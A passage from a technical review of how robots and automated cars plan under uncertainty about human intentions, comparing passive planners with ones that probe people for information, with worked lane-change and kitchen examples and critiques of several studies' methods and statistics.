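| Participants who experienced a collision | 0 of 26 | 8 of 26 | 12 of 26 |
| Average time to finish the task (s) | 65.9 | 60.6 | 58.6 |

A "collision" here means the robot's hand came within 8 cm of the person's. QMDP also left people idle for less time than the fixed order, 0.46 seconds compared with 1.62. But it was significantly slower overall than either alternative, because constant replanning slowed the robot's movements. Participants gave lower ratings after a collision, but the method by itself made no significant difference to the ratings.

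#### Why Javdani and colleagues accept QMDP

Javdani and colleagues acknowledge that QMDP performs poorly when a robot has to gather information deliberately. They accept this weakness partly because QMDP is fast enough for their software to update its prediction and assistance 50 times a second, which makes the arm feel responsive.

They also expect information to arrive when it is needed. While all the likely goals call for the same movement, the robot can make it without knowing which goal is right. Once the goals call for different movements, the person's next input helps show which one is right. They cite earlier research on robot manipulation, in which QMDP did about as well as planners that deliberately gathered information when it was easy to get.

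Probing could also make the arm unpleasant to use. A probing robot would move its hand to wherever the person's inputs would best show which goal they have in mind, which might mean pulling against the person. Javdani and colleagues also cite evidence that people get frustrated when a learning system treats them as a source of answers.

These reasons are plausible, but the studies test only some of them. The results show that acting on a whole belief can beat waiting for a confident prediction. None of the three studies included a planner that probed, so they don't show how much the robot lost by not probing. In the gift-wrapping study, probing was impossible because the model was built on the assumption that the robot's movements had no influence on what the person did.

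The assumption that people keep providing input may also become less accurate as they get used to the help. In the grasping study, some participants who liked QMDP let the arm do most of the task and used the joysticks only to correct it. Fewer inputs give the arm less evidence about the goal, although corrections may be especially informative.

### When passive planning is enough

A passive planner can do well when people reveal themselves without being probed, as a variant of the lane-change example shows. Suppose holding position for a step, still at a cost of 0.3, revealed as much about the driver as a nudge, and the car could keep watching for as long as it liked. QMDP would watch until the steps with braking and the steps without differed by two. It would then merge if the driver had braked more often than not, and drop behind otherwise. Its expected cost would be 2.44, which is the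 optimum. QMDP would still wrongly expect full knowledge after one step, but the error wouldn't change any of its decisions.

The result depends on how quickly the driver gives evidence. If each step of holding were only as informative as the weak nudge, QMDP would wait about 17 steps on average, and its expected total cost would be 7.1, which is higher than if the car dropped behind immediately. A passive robot therefore needs either frequent, informative behaviour from the person or something useful to do while it waits. The feeding robot had both, since it could turn the fork while it watched the joystick.

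The robot also needs to avoid commitments that it can't undo. A fixed-belief planner can work well for an arm, which can change direction a fraction of a second later. In the lane change, the same planner drops behind at once, even if the driver was about to reveal everything. A certainty-equivalent planner is riskier because it may merge on a guess. It is safe only if the guess is very likely to be right or a mistake does little harm.

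Passive planning is also enough when probing wouldn't help, either because the person would behave the same way whatever the robot did or because the same action is best for every hidden state. Sometimes a probe would be informative, but the planner can't predict its effects well enough to justify it. A passive planner still needs a response model to interpret the person's behavior, but it doesn't provoke someone based on a prediction of how they will react.

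The original lane change meets none of these conditions. Holding position reveals nothing, merging is hard to undo, and the right decision depends on the driver.

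## Adding a reward for information

A designer can make the car nudge without having it search through future beliefs, as the POMDP-lite planner did with its bonus for changes in belief. Another form of *explicit dual control* rewards information gain instead. The planner picks the action that minimises

$$C_0(a) - w\,IG(a),$$

where $C_0(a)$ is the expected task cost if the belief never changes and $w$ is a weight in cost units per bit. The calculation is cheap, since it needs only one application of Bayes' rule for each possible reaction. But nothing in the task itself fixes how much delay or discomfort a bit is worth, so $w$ has to come from somewhere else.

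### Testing whether a driver is attentive

Sadigh and colleagues built a planner of this kind in 2016 to find out whether a human driver was attentive or distracted. Its reward at each step is

$$r_t = H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{task}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ multiplies the task reward, so $w = 1/\lambda$, and a larger $\lambda$ means less probing. The task reward is partly for safety, because a planner rewarded only for reducing entropy would have no reason to avoid a collision while probing. Over $N$ steps, the entropy terms sum to $H(b_0) - H(b_N)$ because the intermediate ones cancel. The car therefore gets no extra information reward for learning early in the horizon rather than late.

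To predict reactions, the planner assumes that each type of driver maximises a reward of their own, $R_\theta$, and knows in advance everything the car is about to do:

$$h^*_\theta(a) = \arg\max_h R_\theta(x_0, a, h),$$

where $a$ and $h$ now stand for whole sequences of actions. Sadigh and colleagues learned a general driver's reward from demonstrations in a simulator, then reduced the weight on avoiding collisions to represent a distracted driver. A driver in this model adapts to the car's plan and never tries to change it. Real drivers see only what the car has done so far, although over a short horizon the difference may be small.

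When the planner updates its belief, it allows for drivers making mistakes. The probability of a reaction is proportional to $\exp R_\theta(x,a,h)$, so worse reactions are exponentially less likely. But when it plans, it considers only the best reaction of each type of driver and calculates how far that reaction would shift the belief. This shortcut gives an information gain of 0.52 bits instead of 0.51 for the nudge in the running example. For the weak nudge, which makes 65% of yielding drivers and 35% of others brake, it gives 0.074 bits instead of 0.063, because it ignores the 35% of each type who react the other way.

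#### Following the gradient through the driver's reaction

Steering and acceleration are continuous, so the planner can improve a plan gradually by following the gradient of its total reward $J$. A change in the car's plan affects $J$ directly and also through the driver's reaction:

$$\frac{dJ}{da} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial a} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial h}\,\frac{dh^*_\theta}{da}.$$

The planner calculates this for each type of driver and averages over the belief. The awkward part is $dh^*_\theta/da$, because the reaction is itself the solution to an optimisation problem. *Implicit differentiation* gets around this. At the driver's best reaction, $\partial R_\theta/\partial h = 0$, and this must stay true when the car's plan changes slightly. Differentiating the condition gives

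$$\frac{\partial^2 R_\theta}{\partial h^2}\,\frac{dh^*_\theta}{da} + \frac{\partial^2 R_\theta}{\partial h\,\partial a} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dh^*_\theta}{da} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_\theta}{\partial h^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_\theta}{\partial h\,\partial a}.$$

Suppose, for example, that $a$ is how far the car moves toward the lane, $h$ is the driver's acceleration, and

$$R_k(a,h) = -\tfrac12 h^2 - \tfrac12 k\,(h+a)^2.$$

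The driver dislikes both changing speed and failing to make room, and $k$ sets how much making room matters. The driver's best reaction is $h^* = -ka/(1+k)$, and the formula gives the matching derivative, $-k/(1+k)$. An attentive driver with $k=4$ slows by 0.8 for each unit of nudge, while a distracted driver with $k=0.25$ slows by only 0.2. Their reactions differ by $0.6a$, so a larger nudge makes the two drivers easier to tell apart.

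This small example also shows a weakness of gradient methods. The information from the predicted reactions depends on the size of the nudge and not its direction, so its slope is zero when the nudge is zero. A search that started with no nudge might stay there, even if a larger nudge would be better. Sadigh and colleagues used L-BFGS, a standard gradient method that can stop at a plan that is only locally best. It also relies on reactions changing smoothly, and a driver who suddenly decides to give way would not fit that assumption well.

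#### Three probes in a simulator

Sadigh and colleagues compared this planner with a passive one that updated its belief the same way but had no information reward. They tested both in three traffic situations, first with simulated drivers and then with people.

| Position of the human driver | Passive car | Active car | Active car when a participant was distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the next lane | Keeps to its lane | Nudges into the driver's lane | Moves back to its own lane |
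| Following behind | Drives straight on | Brakes | Brakes less |
| At an intersection | Stays where it is | Inches forward | Stops, or backs up |

In simulation, the active car ended up with a more accurate belief in every case. The passive car sometimes classified distracted drivers as attentive, or the reverse.

In the user study, eight participants aged 21 to 26 drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each drove both attentively and while playing a game on a phone, with the active car and with the passive one. On average, the car assigned a probability of 0.66 to "attentive" when the driver was attentive and 0.34 when the driver was distracted. The active car distinguished attentive from distracted driving better than the passive car did.

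The reported statistics are very strong for a study of eight people. The $F$ value is 3,080 for the difference between attentive and distracted drivers, and 1,445 for the interaction that shows the benefit of probing. If each participant had contributed one average per condition, an $F$ of 3,080 would mean that the difference of 0.32 was almost identical for everyone, with a standard deviation of about 0.016. Sadigh and colleagues included time as a covariate and report no degrees of freedom, so their analysis probably treated every time step as a separate observation. Each belief within a run is an update of the last, so treating them as independent makes p-values much too small. The direction of the result is still believable, because it agrees with the simulations and with how differently the two groups drove when probed.

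Sadigh and colleagues measured how accurate the car's belief was, not how well the car completed a task. They explicitly don't claim a better solution to the full POMDP. Their passive car also had little reason to go near the other driver. A car that needed to change lanes would provoke some reaction anyway, so an information reward may help less in an ordinary merge than it did in this study. They didn't test whether drivers accept being probed.

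### What weight to use

In the running example, the planner chooses between paying nothing for no information, 0.4 for 0.51 bits, and 1.5 for 0.89 bits.

| Weight (cost units per bit) | First action | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.78 | Drop behind | 4 |
| 0.78 to 2.90 | Nudge | 2.88 |
| Above 2.90 | Hard cut-in | 3.19 |

The nudge reduces the task reward by 0.78 for each bit of information gained. The cut-in gains another 0.38 bits but reduces the task reward by a further 1.1, or 2.90 per additional bit. The car therefore nudges when $\lambda$, the coefficient on the task reward, is between 0.34 and 1.28.

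This leaves a wide range of weights that produce the right action, but that range stays the same when the stakes change. If dropping behind had a cost of 1, the nudge would be worth nothing, yet a car with a weight of 1 would still nudge, raising its expected cost from 1 to 1.4. For the costs of dropping behind considered earlier, which range from 1 to 20, the nudge's true value varies from 0 to 7.5 cost units per bit.

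Measuring the value of a probe in a typical situation doesn't reliably give a good weight. In the original lane change, the nudge is worth 1.52 and provides 0.51 bits, or 2.97 per bit. With that weight, the car makes the hard cut-in instead, because a single weight values every bit equally, while the first half bit is worth more than the next 0.38 bits.

A fixed weight also fails to reproduce the best plan when the car can nudge repeatedly. Suppose nudges are the only probes available and the planner looks one reaction ahead each time. The best plan is to nudge again if the driver brakes and give up if the driver doesn't. But a second nudge would provide 0.15 bits of information if the driver brakes and 0.28 if the driver doesn't, so the information reward is larger when the car should give up. With a weight between 1.43 and 2.60, the car nudges again only if the driver doesn't brake, and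 its expected cost is 2.95, which is worse than the 2.88 from a single nudge. With a weight slightly above 2.60, it nudges again in both cases, and its expected cost is 2.68, close to the best plan's 2.63.

An information reward can make a planner perform worse if the planner already anticipates what it will learn, because it then counts the benefit of a probe twice, through better decisions and through the reward. In the one-probe example, adding the reward to the exact solution with any weight above 0.81 would switch the car from the nudge to the cut-in.

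Designers mostly tune the weight by trial and error. Sadigh and colleagues chose $\lambda$ experimentally and mention existing methods for adapting it over time. A weight tuned this way reflects the stakes in the situations used for tuning and may be wrong elsewhere. This may be one reason why baselines that reward information gain have performed worse than the methods they were compared with in both cooking and driving experiments.

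### Whether active inference avoids the choice

*Active inference*, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, seems to offer a way out. An agent chooses the action with the lowest *expected free energy*, which one can write as

$$G(a) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln P^*(o)\big] - IG(a).$$

$P^*(o)$ is a probability distribution over outcomes $o$ that gives higher probability to outcomes the agent prefers. The first term penalises outcomes the agent doesn't want, and the second rewards information. Both are measured in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits), so they can be added without an explicit weight.

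To apply this to the lane change, a designer has to turn costs into preferred probabilities. A natural way is to make $P^*(o)$ proportional to $e^{-C(o)/T}$, where $C(o)$ is the cost of an outcome and $T$ sets how sharply preference falls as cost rises. Minimising $G$ then means minimising expected cost minus $T$ times the information gain in nats, which rewards information at $0.69\,T$ per bit. The fixed-belief planner nudges when $T$ is between 1.13 and 4.19.

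If the designer set $T=1$, the weight would be 0.69, and the car would drop behind without probing. But the cost units are arbitrary. Halving every cost while keeping $T=1$ would make the car nudge, even though neither the decision problem nor its exact solution would change. So with expected free energy, the designer still chooses the weight, but by setting the strength of the preferences. That could help if the designer had an independent reason for saying how much more probable a good outcome should be than a bad one.

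A robot can avoid the trade-off if gathering information doesn't interfere with the task. *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm* (Paterson, Stein and colleagues, 2026) simulates an arm with three to six links that has to touch two out of four objects at once. Only a simulated user knows which two. One component chooses the possible movement that would be most informative about the targets and shows it to the user, who signals satisfaction or dissatisfaction. A second component then plans the arm's actual movement. The arm stays still while the user is consulted, so the first component can maximise information gain without weighing it against progress on the task.

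The second component could in principle also receive an information reward, but Paterson and colleagues switched this off in all their experiments. The component scores a movement by the squared shortfall in covering each likely target, divided by $2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is a parameter they set. With the information reward on, $\sigma$ would have set the weight between the two goals, and halving it would have made task performance count four times as much relative to information. The arm succeeded less often than one given the targets directly, even though the questioner's model of the user was correct by design.

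### Restoring a reason to learn

A planner may need an information reward because of how it searches. *Anytime Game-Theoretic Planning with Active Reasoning About Humans' Latent States* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) plans a merge as a fixed sequence of eight actions, half a second apart, and re-plans after the first. This keeps the search small enough to run eight times a second on a laptop. But because the sequence is fixed in advance, the planner assigns no value to provoking a reaction from the driver. It estimates the value of the rest of the task much as QMDP does, by averaging over the ways the driver might reason as if the car will know the right one once the sequence ends. This assigns no value to learning either, so Tian and colleagues add the information reward to compensate.

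The hidden state in the model is how a driver reasons about other drivers. A level-0 driver treats other cars as static obstacles. A level-1 driver assumes everyone else is at level 0, so drives cautiously. A level-2 driver expects others to be cautious and drives aggressively. A second hidden quantity describes how consistently the driver picks good actions.

The weight on information is proportional to the current entropy of the belief, so it shrinks as the car learns. This discourages pointless probing late in an encounter, but someone still has to choose the constant of proportionality. In the running example, the car makes a first nudge if that constant is between 0.80 and 2.99. The weight depends on how uncertain the car is, not on how much the answer matters. In the earlier case, where a lorry forces the car to drop behind regardless of what the driver is like, the weight would be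 no lower, so the car would still nudge.

Tian and colleagues handle safety with a limit instead of a penalty. The planner discards any action that would give the two cars more than a 1 in 160 (0.625%) chance of overlapping at that step, which keeps the total over eight steps to 5%. If no action meets the limit, the planner picks the one that exceeds it least. Such a limit can require the car to gather information before it acts. If merging in front of a non-yielding driver counted as unsafe in the running example, the car could not merge until the driver had braked in response to three nudges in a row, because the risk after two would still be 0.8%.

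One of the planners Tian and colleagues used for comparison differs from their active planner only in having no information reward, so comparing the two shows the reward's effect. In 50 simulated merges with a cautious driver and 50 with an aggressive one, the active planner identified the driver's hidden state more effectively and merged sooner on average, but it was not clearly safer. In further tests, both planners avoided collisions and deadlocks in more than 95% of runs, which Tian and colleagues attribute to the planners' shared driver model and safety limit.

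They also ran a study in which ten people drove the other car in a simulator, three times with each planner. The active car did worse than the others in the first few steps, while it was probing, but then completed the merge more effectively. About 60% of the participants appeared to be level-1 drivers. This study is better evidence for probing than the 2016 one because it measured how well the car did its task. But the group was small, and the simulated drivers came from the same family of models that the planner used to interpret them. *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions* (Dai, Bae and Isele, 2023) uses a similar model of drivers' reasoning for lane changes. It adapts the POMDP's states and actions as the car drives to keep planning fast enough for real time.

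### Rewarding a change of mind

Entropy measures certainty, but a designer might prefer to reward actions that put the current belief to the test. Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, reward the distance between the car's present belief and the belief it expects to have at the end of the horizon. Their measure is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*,

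$$D(b,b') = H\!\left(\frac{b+b'}{2}\right) - \frac{H(b)+H(b')}{2}.$$

If the driver fails to brake, the car's belief falls from 0.9 to 0.5, as in an earlier example, and the divergence is 0.15 bits. If the driver brakes, the belief rises to 0.99 and the divergence is only 0.03 bits. The car therefore gets a larger reward when the driver surprises it by not braking, even though this leaves it less certain.

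The two measures are more similar than this suggests. On average over all the reactions the car might see, the fall in entropy equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new belief from the old, another standard measure of how far the belief moves. Information gain therefore also rewards surprises on average. But the two measures give different values, so a weight tuned for one won't suit the other. With Jensen–Shannon divergence, the limits in the running example are about 2.8 and 8.6 instead of 0.78 and 2.90.

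Wang and colleagues balance learning against driving mainly with a schedule. The car alternates between five seconds of watching and five seconds of probing. A safety term, whose weight they chose by experiment, stays active during the probes. This schedule suits car-following, which can last a minute, but a short merge could end before the first probe.

In one simulation, a human driver follows the automated car at 20 m/s but would like to drive at 25. After 50 seconds, the probing car estimates this preferred speed at 23.6 m/s, and the passive car estimates it at 19.9. The probing car then deliberately blocks the driver to prompt a move to the faster lane, where the driver's speed rises by 20%. In another simulation, the car estimates how large a gap the driver needs to change lanes. After 70 seconds, its estimate is 48 metres with probing and 109 without. Using the smaller estimate, it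 can open a gap with about 40% less braking and accelerating of its own.

Wang and colleagues attribute the passive car's errors to a lack of exploration, but its response model must also cause some of them. When a driver is stuck behind the passive car, the car assigns more and more probability to the driver wanting to go no faster than the car is going. If the model allowed for the driver being stuck, the car would infer that the driver wants to go at least that fast, and how much faster would remain uncertain. Probing therefore helped here partly by making up for the model's misinterpretation of the driver's behavior.

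### Learning from predicted paths

Modern driving systems often predict other vehicles with neural networks, which propose several possible paths and give each a probability. Gadginmath, Nawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Active Probing with Multimodal Predictions for Motion Planning*, use such predictions in an objective with three weighted parts, for task performance, safety and information:

$$\alpha_1 R_{\text{task}} + \alpha_2\, \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{safe}}] + \alpha_3 \sum_i \text{Info}_i.$$

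The information term covers every nearby driver $i$. The car tries to learn how much each driver cares about things like safety, comfort and progress.

The predicted probabilities don't depend on what the car does next, so on their own they can't show that a nudge would be informative. Gadginmath and colleagues therefore adjust them. If the predictor gives path $k$ a probability $p_k$, the adjusted probability is

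$$\hat p_k(a,\theta) = \frac{p_k\, e^{R_\theta(k,a)}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{R_\theta(j,a)}},$$

where $R_\theta(k,a)$ is how much a driver of type $\theta$ would like path $k$ given the car's plan. Suppose the predictor considers braking and not braking equally likely. If a nudge makes braking better by 2.2 for a yielding driver and worse by 2.2 for a non-yielding one, the adjusted probabilities of braking are 0.90 and 0.10, as in the running example.

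The adjustment carries over the predictor's mistakes. If the predictor assigned braking a probability of only 0.1, the same driver rewards would produce adjusted probabilities of 0.50 and 0.01, and the nudge's information gain would fall from 0.51 bits to 0.25. With a weight of 1 on information, the car would then drop behind instead of nudging. Gadginmath and colleagues warn that the predictor isn't entirely reliable, especially in situations unlike its training data.

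For safety, the car tries to keep a distance from each predicted path that is proportional to a risk score,

$$p_k\left(1 + e^{-\alpha W_k}\right),$$

where $W_k$ measures how far the predicted path is from the car's intended one, allowing for uncertainty in both, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the risk falls with that distance. The bracket always lies between 1 and 2, so the score depends mostly on how likely the path is. The car may therefore pass quite close to a path that is unlikely but would lead to a crash. The safe distance is also a penalty in the objective and not a firm limit, so the three weights matter for safety as well as for learning. On their project page, Gadginmath and colleagues also mention a risk threshold that rules out dangerous probes.

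In tests on merges and busy intersections in the MetaDrive driving simulator, the planner reportedly was safer and completed more tasks than other recent planners.

### Limiting the worst outcomes of a probe

Chakravarty and colleagues built their 2026 planner as an improvement on those of Wang and colleagues and Gadginmath and colleagues, and compared it with both. Its belief covers a driver's broad intent $\pi$ and the particular way of carrying it out, $w_i$. At each step, the planner minimises the sum of an information term and an *influence* term. The influence term measures how far the car's motion is from a target that should encourage cooperation. The information term looks only one step ahead:

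$$J_{\text{probe}}(a) = \lambda_H\, \mathbb{E}\big[H(\pi', w')\big],$$

where the primes mark the belief after the driver's next reaction. The printed formula has a minus sign, which would reward confusion in a quantity the planner minimises, but the description makes clear that the aim is to reduce entropy.

The entropy here is the entropy of the intents plus, for each intent, the entropy of the ways of carrying it out. A true joint entropy would multiply this second entropy by the probability of the intent. Without that weighting, the car can get as much reward for learning how an aggressive driver would cut in as for learning how a cautious one would slow down, even when it estimates that the driver is almost certainly cautious.

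A separate constraint limits *conditional value-at-risk*, the average cost over the worst few per cent of outcomes. In the running example, merging after the driver has braked once has an expected cost of 1.38, but there is a 7% chance that the driver won't yield, so the worst 5% of outcomes all cost 20. After the driver brakes twice, the average cost of the worst 5% drops to 3.3. A limit on this average would forbid merging after one brake and might allow it after two, whatever the weight on information.

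For each way the driver might behave, Chakravarty and colleagues simulate 100 futures and estimate the tail from the five worst. They find a separate control that meets the limit for each behaviour, then apply the average of those controls, weighted by how probable each behaviour is believed to be. Averaging weakens the guarantee. If moving ahead is safe with a yielding driver and dropping back is safe with an aggressive one, a compromise may not be safe with either.

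They ran each planner 500 times in a lane merge and 500 times at an intersection without signals.

| Planner | Successful merges | Time to merge (s) | Successful crossings | Time to cross (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (probes) | 82% | 6.80 | 78% | 8.02 |
| Risk-aware planner without probing | 87% | 4.72 | 84% | 5.78 |
| Gadginmath and colleagues (probes) | 92% | 5.25 | 88% | 6.80 |
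| Chakravarty and colleagues (probes) | 96% | 2.03 | 94% | 4.14 |

With 500 runs each, a difference between 92% and 96% is unlikely to be chance. Its cause is much harder to identify, because the new planner differs from the others in its two-level belief, its influence term and its treatment of tail risk, as well as in how it probes. Chakravarty and colleagues don't report a version with the information weight set to zero and everything else unchanged, the comparison that made the results from Tian and colleagues informative. The planner that never probes also beat one of the probing planners on both success and speed, so a reward for information doesn't determine the ranking by itself.

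The tests may favour the new planner in other ways. The weight of 0.5 on information was among the settings that performed best across the runs, and Chakravarty and colleagues don't say how much they tuned the other planners. Their simulated drivers follow fixed rules and react predictably to probes, so their reactions are easier to interpret than a person's would be.

It's also unclear how much the car learned about these drivers and how much it changed them. In the merge the paper describes in detail, the car's belief shifts from aggressive to neutral to cooperative as the driver reacts. The paper says that probing influenced the driver's decision to yield, but the car's belief update treats the driver's intent as fixed. The merge may have succeeded because the probe persuaded a reluctant driver to give way, rather than because the car discovered a cooperative one.

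Some of the planner's failures happened in dense, very fast traffic. The car had little room for a useful probe, so it sometimes misjudged an aggressive driver, committed to an unsafe path, and crashed or failed to finish. Chakravarty and colleagues suggest planning probes several steps ahead. This might help the car start a gentle probe while it still has room, but it would bring back some of the computation that a one-step reward avoids.

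## Steering shared tasks toward revealing choices

A probe in traffic usually delays the car or unsettles the other driver. In a shared kitchen, a robot can sometimes do useful work and learn what the cook is making at the same time, if the work leaves the cook a choice that depends on the recipe. To plan this, the robot has to recognise situations in which people with different goals would act differently. Ghose and colleagues (2026) call these *critical decision points*.

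They score a situation by how much the possible goals disagree about the person's next action. Let $\bar\pi_g(h \mid x)$ be the chance that a person with goal $g$ takes action $h$ in situation $x$, averaged over the different ways of pursuing that goal. The *disagreement score* is

$$M(x) = \sum_{g<g'} D\big(\bar\pi_g(\cdot \mid x),\, \bar\pi_{g'}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $D$ is a distance between two probability distributions and the sum covers every pair of goals. In tasks such as cooking, the probabilities also depend on earlier actions. A situation counts as a critical decision point if its score exceeds a threshold that the designer chooses.

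One option for $D$ is the total variation distance. With only two possible reactions, this is how much the probability of either reaction differs between the two goals. In the lane change, the score is 0.8 after a nudge, 0.98 after a hard cut-in and 0 after holding position.

### Disagreement and information gain

The disagreement score does not depend on the robot's belief. After a nudge, the score is 0.8 whether the car's estimate that the driver will yield is 60% or 99%, while the information gain falls from 0.51 bits to 0.02. A robot can therefore calculate scores for a whole map in advance. But the score also counts disagreements that no longer matter. Thirty recipes form 435 pairs, and the formula weights them all equally, even if the cook's behaviour has made all but two of the recipes very unlikely.

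The two measures are more closely related than this suggests. Information gain can also take the form

$$IG = H\Big(\sum_g b(g)\,\bar\pi_g\Big) - \sum_g b(g)\,H(\bar\pi_g),$$

where $H$ is now the entropy of the person's next action. This is how unpredictable the action is to the robot, minus how unpredictable it would be on average if the robot knew the goal. The result is zero exactly when all the goals that the robot still considers possible predict the same behaviour. So information gain also measures disagreement between goals, but it weights them by how likely they are.

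### Leaving the telling step to the cook

Suppose a cook is equally likely to be making pancakes or muffins. The only things left to fetch are flour, which both recipes need, and either a frying pan or a muffin tin. The cook and the robot take turns, the robot goes next, and the cook picks at random among the useful steps that remain.

If the robot fetches the flour, the cook has to fetch the pan or the tin, which reveals the recipe. The disagreement score is 1, the information gain is 1 bit, and neither wastes a step. If the robot guesses and fetches the frying pan, it is wrong half the time, and they then need an extra step. The cook's next move is also less informative, at 0.31 bits, because a muffin cook might fetch the flour before the tin.

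The robot has to wait longer for a revealing choice when more shared ingredients are left. If three remain at the cook's turn, the cook reaches for the pan or tin a quarter of the time, compared with a third of the time if two remain and half the time if one does. Each shared ingredient the robot fetches therefore makes the cook's next move more likely to be revealing.

In this example, the robot doesn't need a reward for information to choose the flour. Flour is useful for both recipes and the frying pan for only one, so a fixed-belief planner would fetch the flour too. A reward for information would matter if the robot could instead wash a bowl that both recipes need but that the cook would never wash. Washing the bowl might help as much as fetching the flour, but the cook could then fetch the flour, which would reveal nothing about the recipe.

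### Thirty recipes in a simulated kitchen

Ghose and colleagues tested their method on 30 recipes, all variants of oatmeal, parfait, pasta, salad, smoothie or stew. A simulated cook and a robot take turns, and the cook goes first. Neither can wait or repeat a step. This restriction helps the method considerably, because a real cook could put off choosing between the pan and the tin.

The robot looks four moves ahead and considers only the five most likely actions at each move. It estimates the probability of each recipe with a neural network trained on 10,000 valid sequences of steps per recipe. The network identified the right recipe for 84% of the sequences held back from training.

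*Too Many Cooks* (2021) introduced one of the comparison methods, *Bayesian Delegation*, in which each agent infers which part of the task the others are doing and chooses its own part to fit. Another method adapted the 2016 information-gain planner for attentive and distracted drivers. The last was a version of the critical-decision-point method that ignores earlier actions. Without mistakes, the recipes took an average of 18.7 steps. The results below are averages over all 30 recipes and three trials.

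| Method | Extra steps | Approximate share of the robot's moves wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.70 | 7% |
| Information-gain maximisation | 7.02 | 55% |
| Version that ignores history | 9.46 | 67% |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 74% |

The last column assumes that the robot makes half the moves and causes every extra step, since the simulated cook makes no mistakes. The full method usually made its first correct guess in the first third of the task and its last wrong guess around the middle. The version that ignored history chose combinations that no recipe uses, such as a glass and salt.

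Ghose and colleagues also ran two cases with a real robot arm, in which one of the researchers played the cook. For a kale and tomato smoothie, the full method took one extra step, while the others took seven to ten. For a nut and chocolate parfait, it took three, while the others took eight to ten. These cases show that the system can run on a real robot, but they give little evidence of how other people would respond.

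#### What the planner rewards

The planner adds two terms and chooses the future with the lowest total:

$$\lambda_1\, G(F) + \lambda_2\, \text{dissimilarity}\big(b_{\text{past}},\, b_{\text{future}}\big).$$

$G(F)$, the *generality* of a sequence of future actions $F$, measures how often the possible recipes would produce $F$. The other term, *dissimilarity*, compares the recipes suggested by past actions with those suggested by future ones. It replaces the disagreement score, so the cooking experiment doesn't test that score directly. Ghose and colleagues set the weights by experiment, at 1 for generality and 10 for dissimilarity.

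The signs in this formula don't match the description. The robot is supposed to prefer general actions and large changes in belief, but minimising the total penalises both. The paper's general algorithm has the same problem, since it adds the disagreement score to a cost that it minimises. Ghose and colleagues calculate "dissimilarity" with cosine similarity, which is higher when two beliefs are more alike. If they used it unchanged, the second term would have the correct sign, but the first would still be wrong.

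Tests of each term alone suggest another explanation. With only the generality term, the robot predicted recipes well but wasted steps by avoiding specific actions. With only the second term, it wasted fewer steps but predicted poorly. The second term therefore seems to favour actions that fit what the cook has already done, rather than reward learning. Ghose and colleagues say at one point that it encourages actions relevant to the cook's goal. If it does work this way, the full method has no separate reward for information, and the robot learns mainly because it does the general steps and leaves the specific ones to the cook.

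The look-ahead is also weak because it draws the cook's moves only from the most likely recipe. In the lane change, a planner that did this would predict only a yielding driver's reactions. It would calculate that a nudge raises the probability of a yielding driver from 0.60 to 0.85 on average, although correct predictions would leave the average at 0.60. It could also miss useful evidence. If only yielding drivers flash their headlights and the car estimates that the driver probably won't yield, the look-ahead will never include a flash.

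### Whether the result counts against information gain

Ghose and colleagues argue that maximising information gain is short-sighted when recipes share many steps. But their version of the information-gain planner also rewards the robot for following the most likely recipe and penalises it for departing from it. Early on, when many recipes fit, the most likely one is often wrong. Their version of Bayesian Delegation has a similar reward and looks only two moves ahead. Their full method favours actions that suit many recipes, so it differs from these baselines in how it helps as well as in how it learns.

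The information-gain robot may also have treated its own actions as evidence of what the person wanted. In the smoothie case it fetched an onion, which Ghose and colleagues attribute to its attempt to narrow down the recipes. The robot's choice to fetch an onion isn't evidence of what the cook wants, although the cook's reaction might be. Javdani and colleagues designed their shared-autonomy software to avoid this mistake.

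In a fairer test, the robot would combine information gain with the generality term and predict how cooks with each possible goal would react, with everything else unchanged. Without such a test, the experiment is mainly evidence against this adaptation of information gain. The results do suggest that a robot should not commit to its best guess while many recipes are still possible.

### Hide-and-seek

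A game of hide-and-seek tests the disagreement score more directly. *Planning with Critical Decision Points* (Ghose, Lewkowicz and colleagues, 2024) used the game to introduce the idea, and the 2026 paper includes it too. A robot seeker tries to catch a second robot, the hider, which a person or a program controls. The hider follows one of several strategies for reaching a hiding place and makes a fixed evasive move whenever it sees the seeker.

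The seeker divides the map into a grid and works out in advance where each strategy would take the hider next from each cell. It marks the cells where the divergence between strategies reaches 4. During the game, it favours plans that bring the hider close to one of these cells. It can show itself to trigger the evasive move, then get out of sight and watch which way the hider goes. The objective has the correct sign here, because the planner minimises the hider's distance from the nearest marked cell.

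In four simulated environments, with 20 games per experiment, this seeker caught the hider sooner than one that explored at random and one that only tried to get closer. In a real room, a researcher steered the hider through six strategies, with five trials each. The seeker took 27 steps on average, compared with 66 for random exploration and 51 for direct pursuit.

These games measure success at the task, which is better evidence than accurate guesses alone. But some of the difference between the full method and the direct pursuer may come from better concealment. The full method also tries to stay out of the hider's view near critical decision points, while the direct pursuer does not and kept setting off the evasive move. A real opponent might also learn to ignore the seeker's feints.

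A seeker that guesses wrong loses only time, but its planning rule would be dangerous on a road. The rule calculates a cost for each action under each possible strategy, divides that cost by the strategy's probability, and picks the action with the lowest result. In the lane change, merging in front of a driver who yields has a cost of 0. Dividing that by the 0.6 probability of yielding still gives 0, so the car would merge despite the 0.4 probability that the driver won't yield.

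### Making a user's commands more telling

Some people with severe motor impairments steer robots with a sip-and-puff device, which turns breaths into commands. The device can move the robot in only one dimension at a time, so the user has to keep switching modes, and each command gives little evidence of where the user wants to go. *Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control* (Gopinath, Thompson and Argall, 2022) describes a robot that moves to a position, or switches to a mode, in which the next command will reveal more about the user's goal.

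Suppose two targets are equally likely, one ahead to the left and the other ahead to the right. The user would give the same command for both in the forward mode, but would sip for one and puff for the other in the sideways mode. If the device registers the wrong command 10% of the time, switching to the sideways mode raises the information gain from 0 to 0.53 bits.

The robot scores each state $s$, which consists of a position and a mode, by

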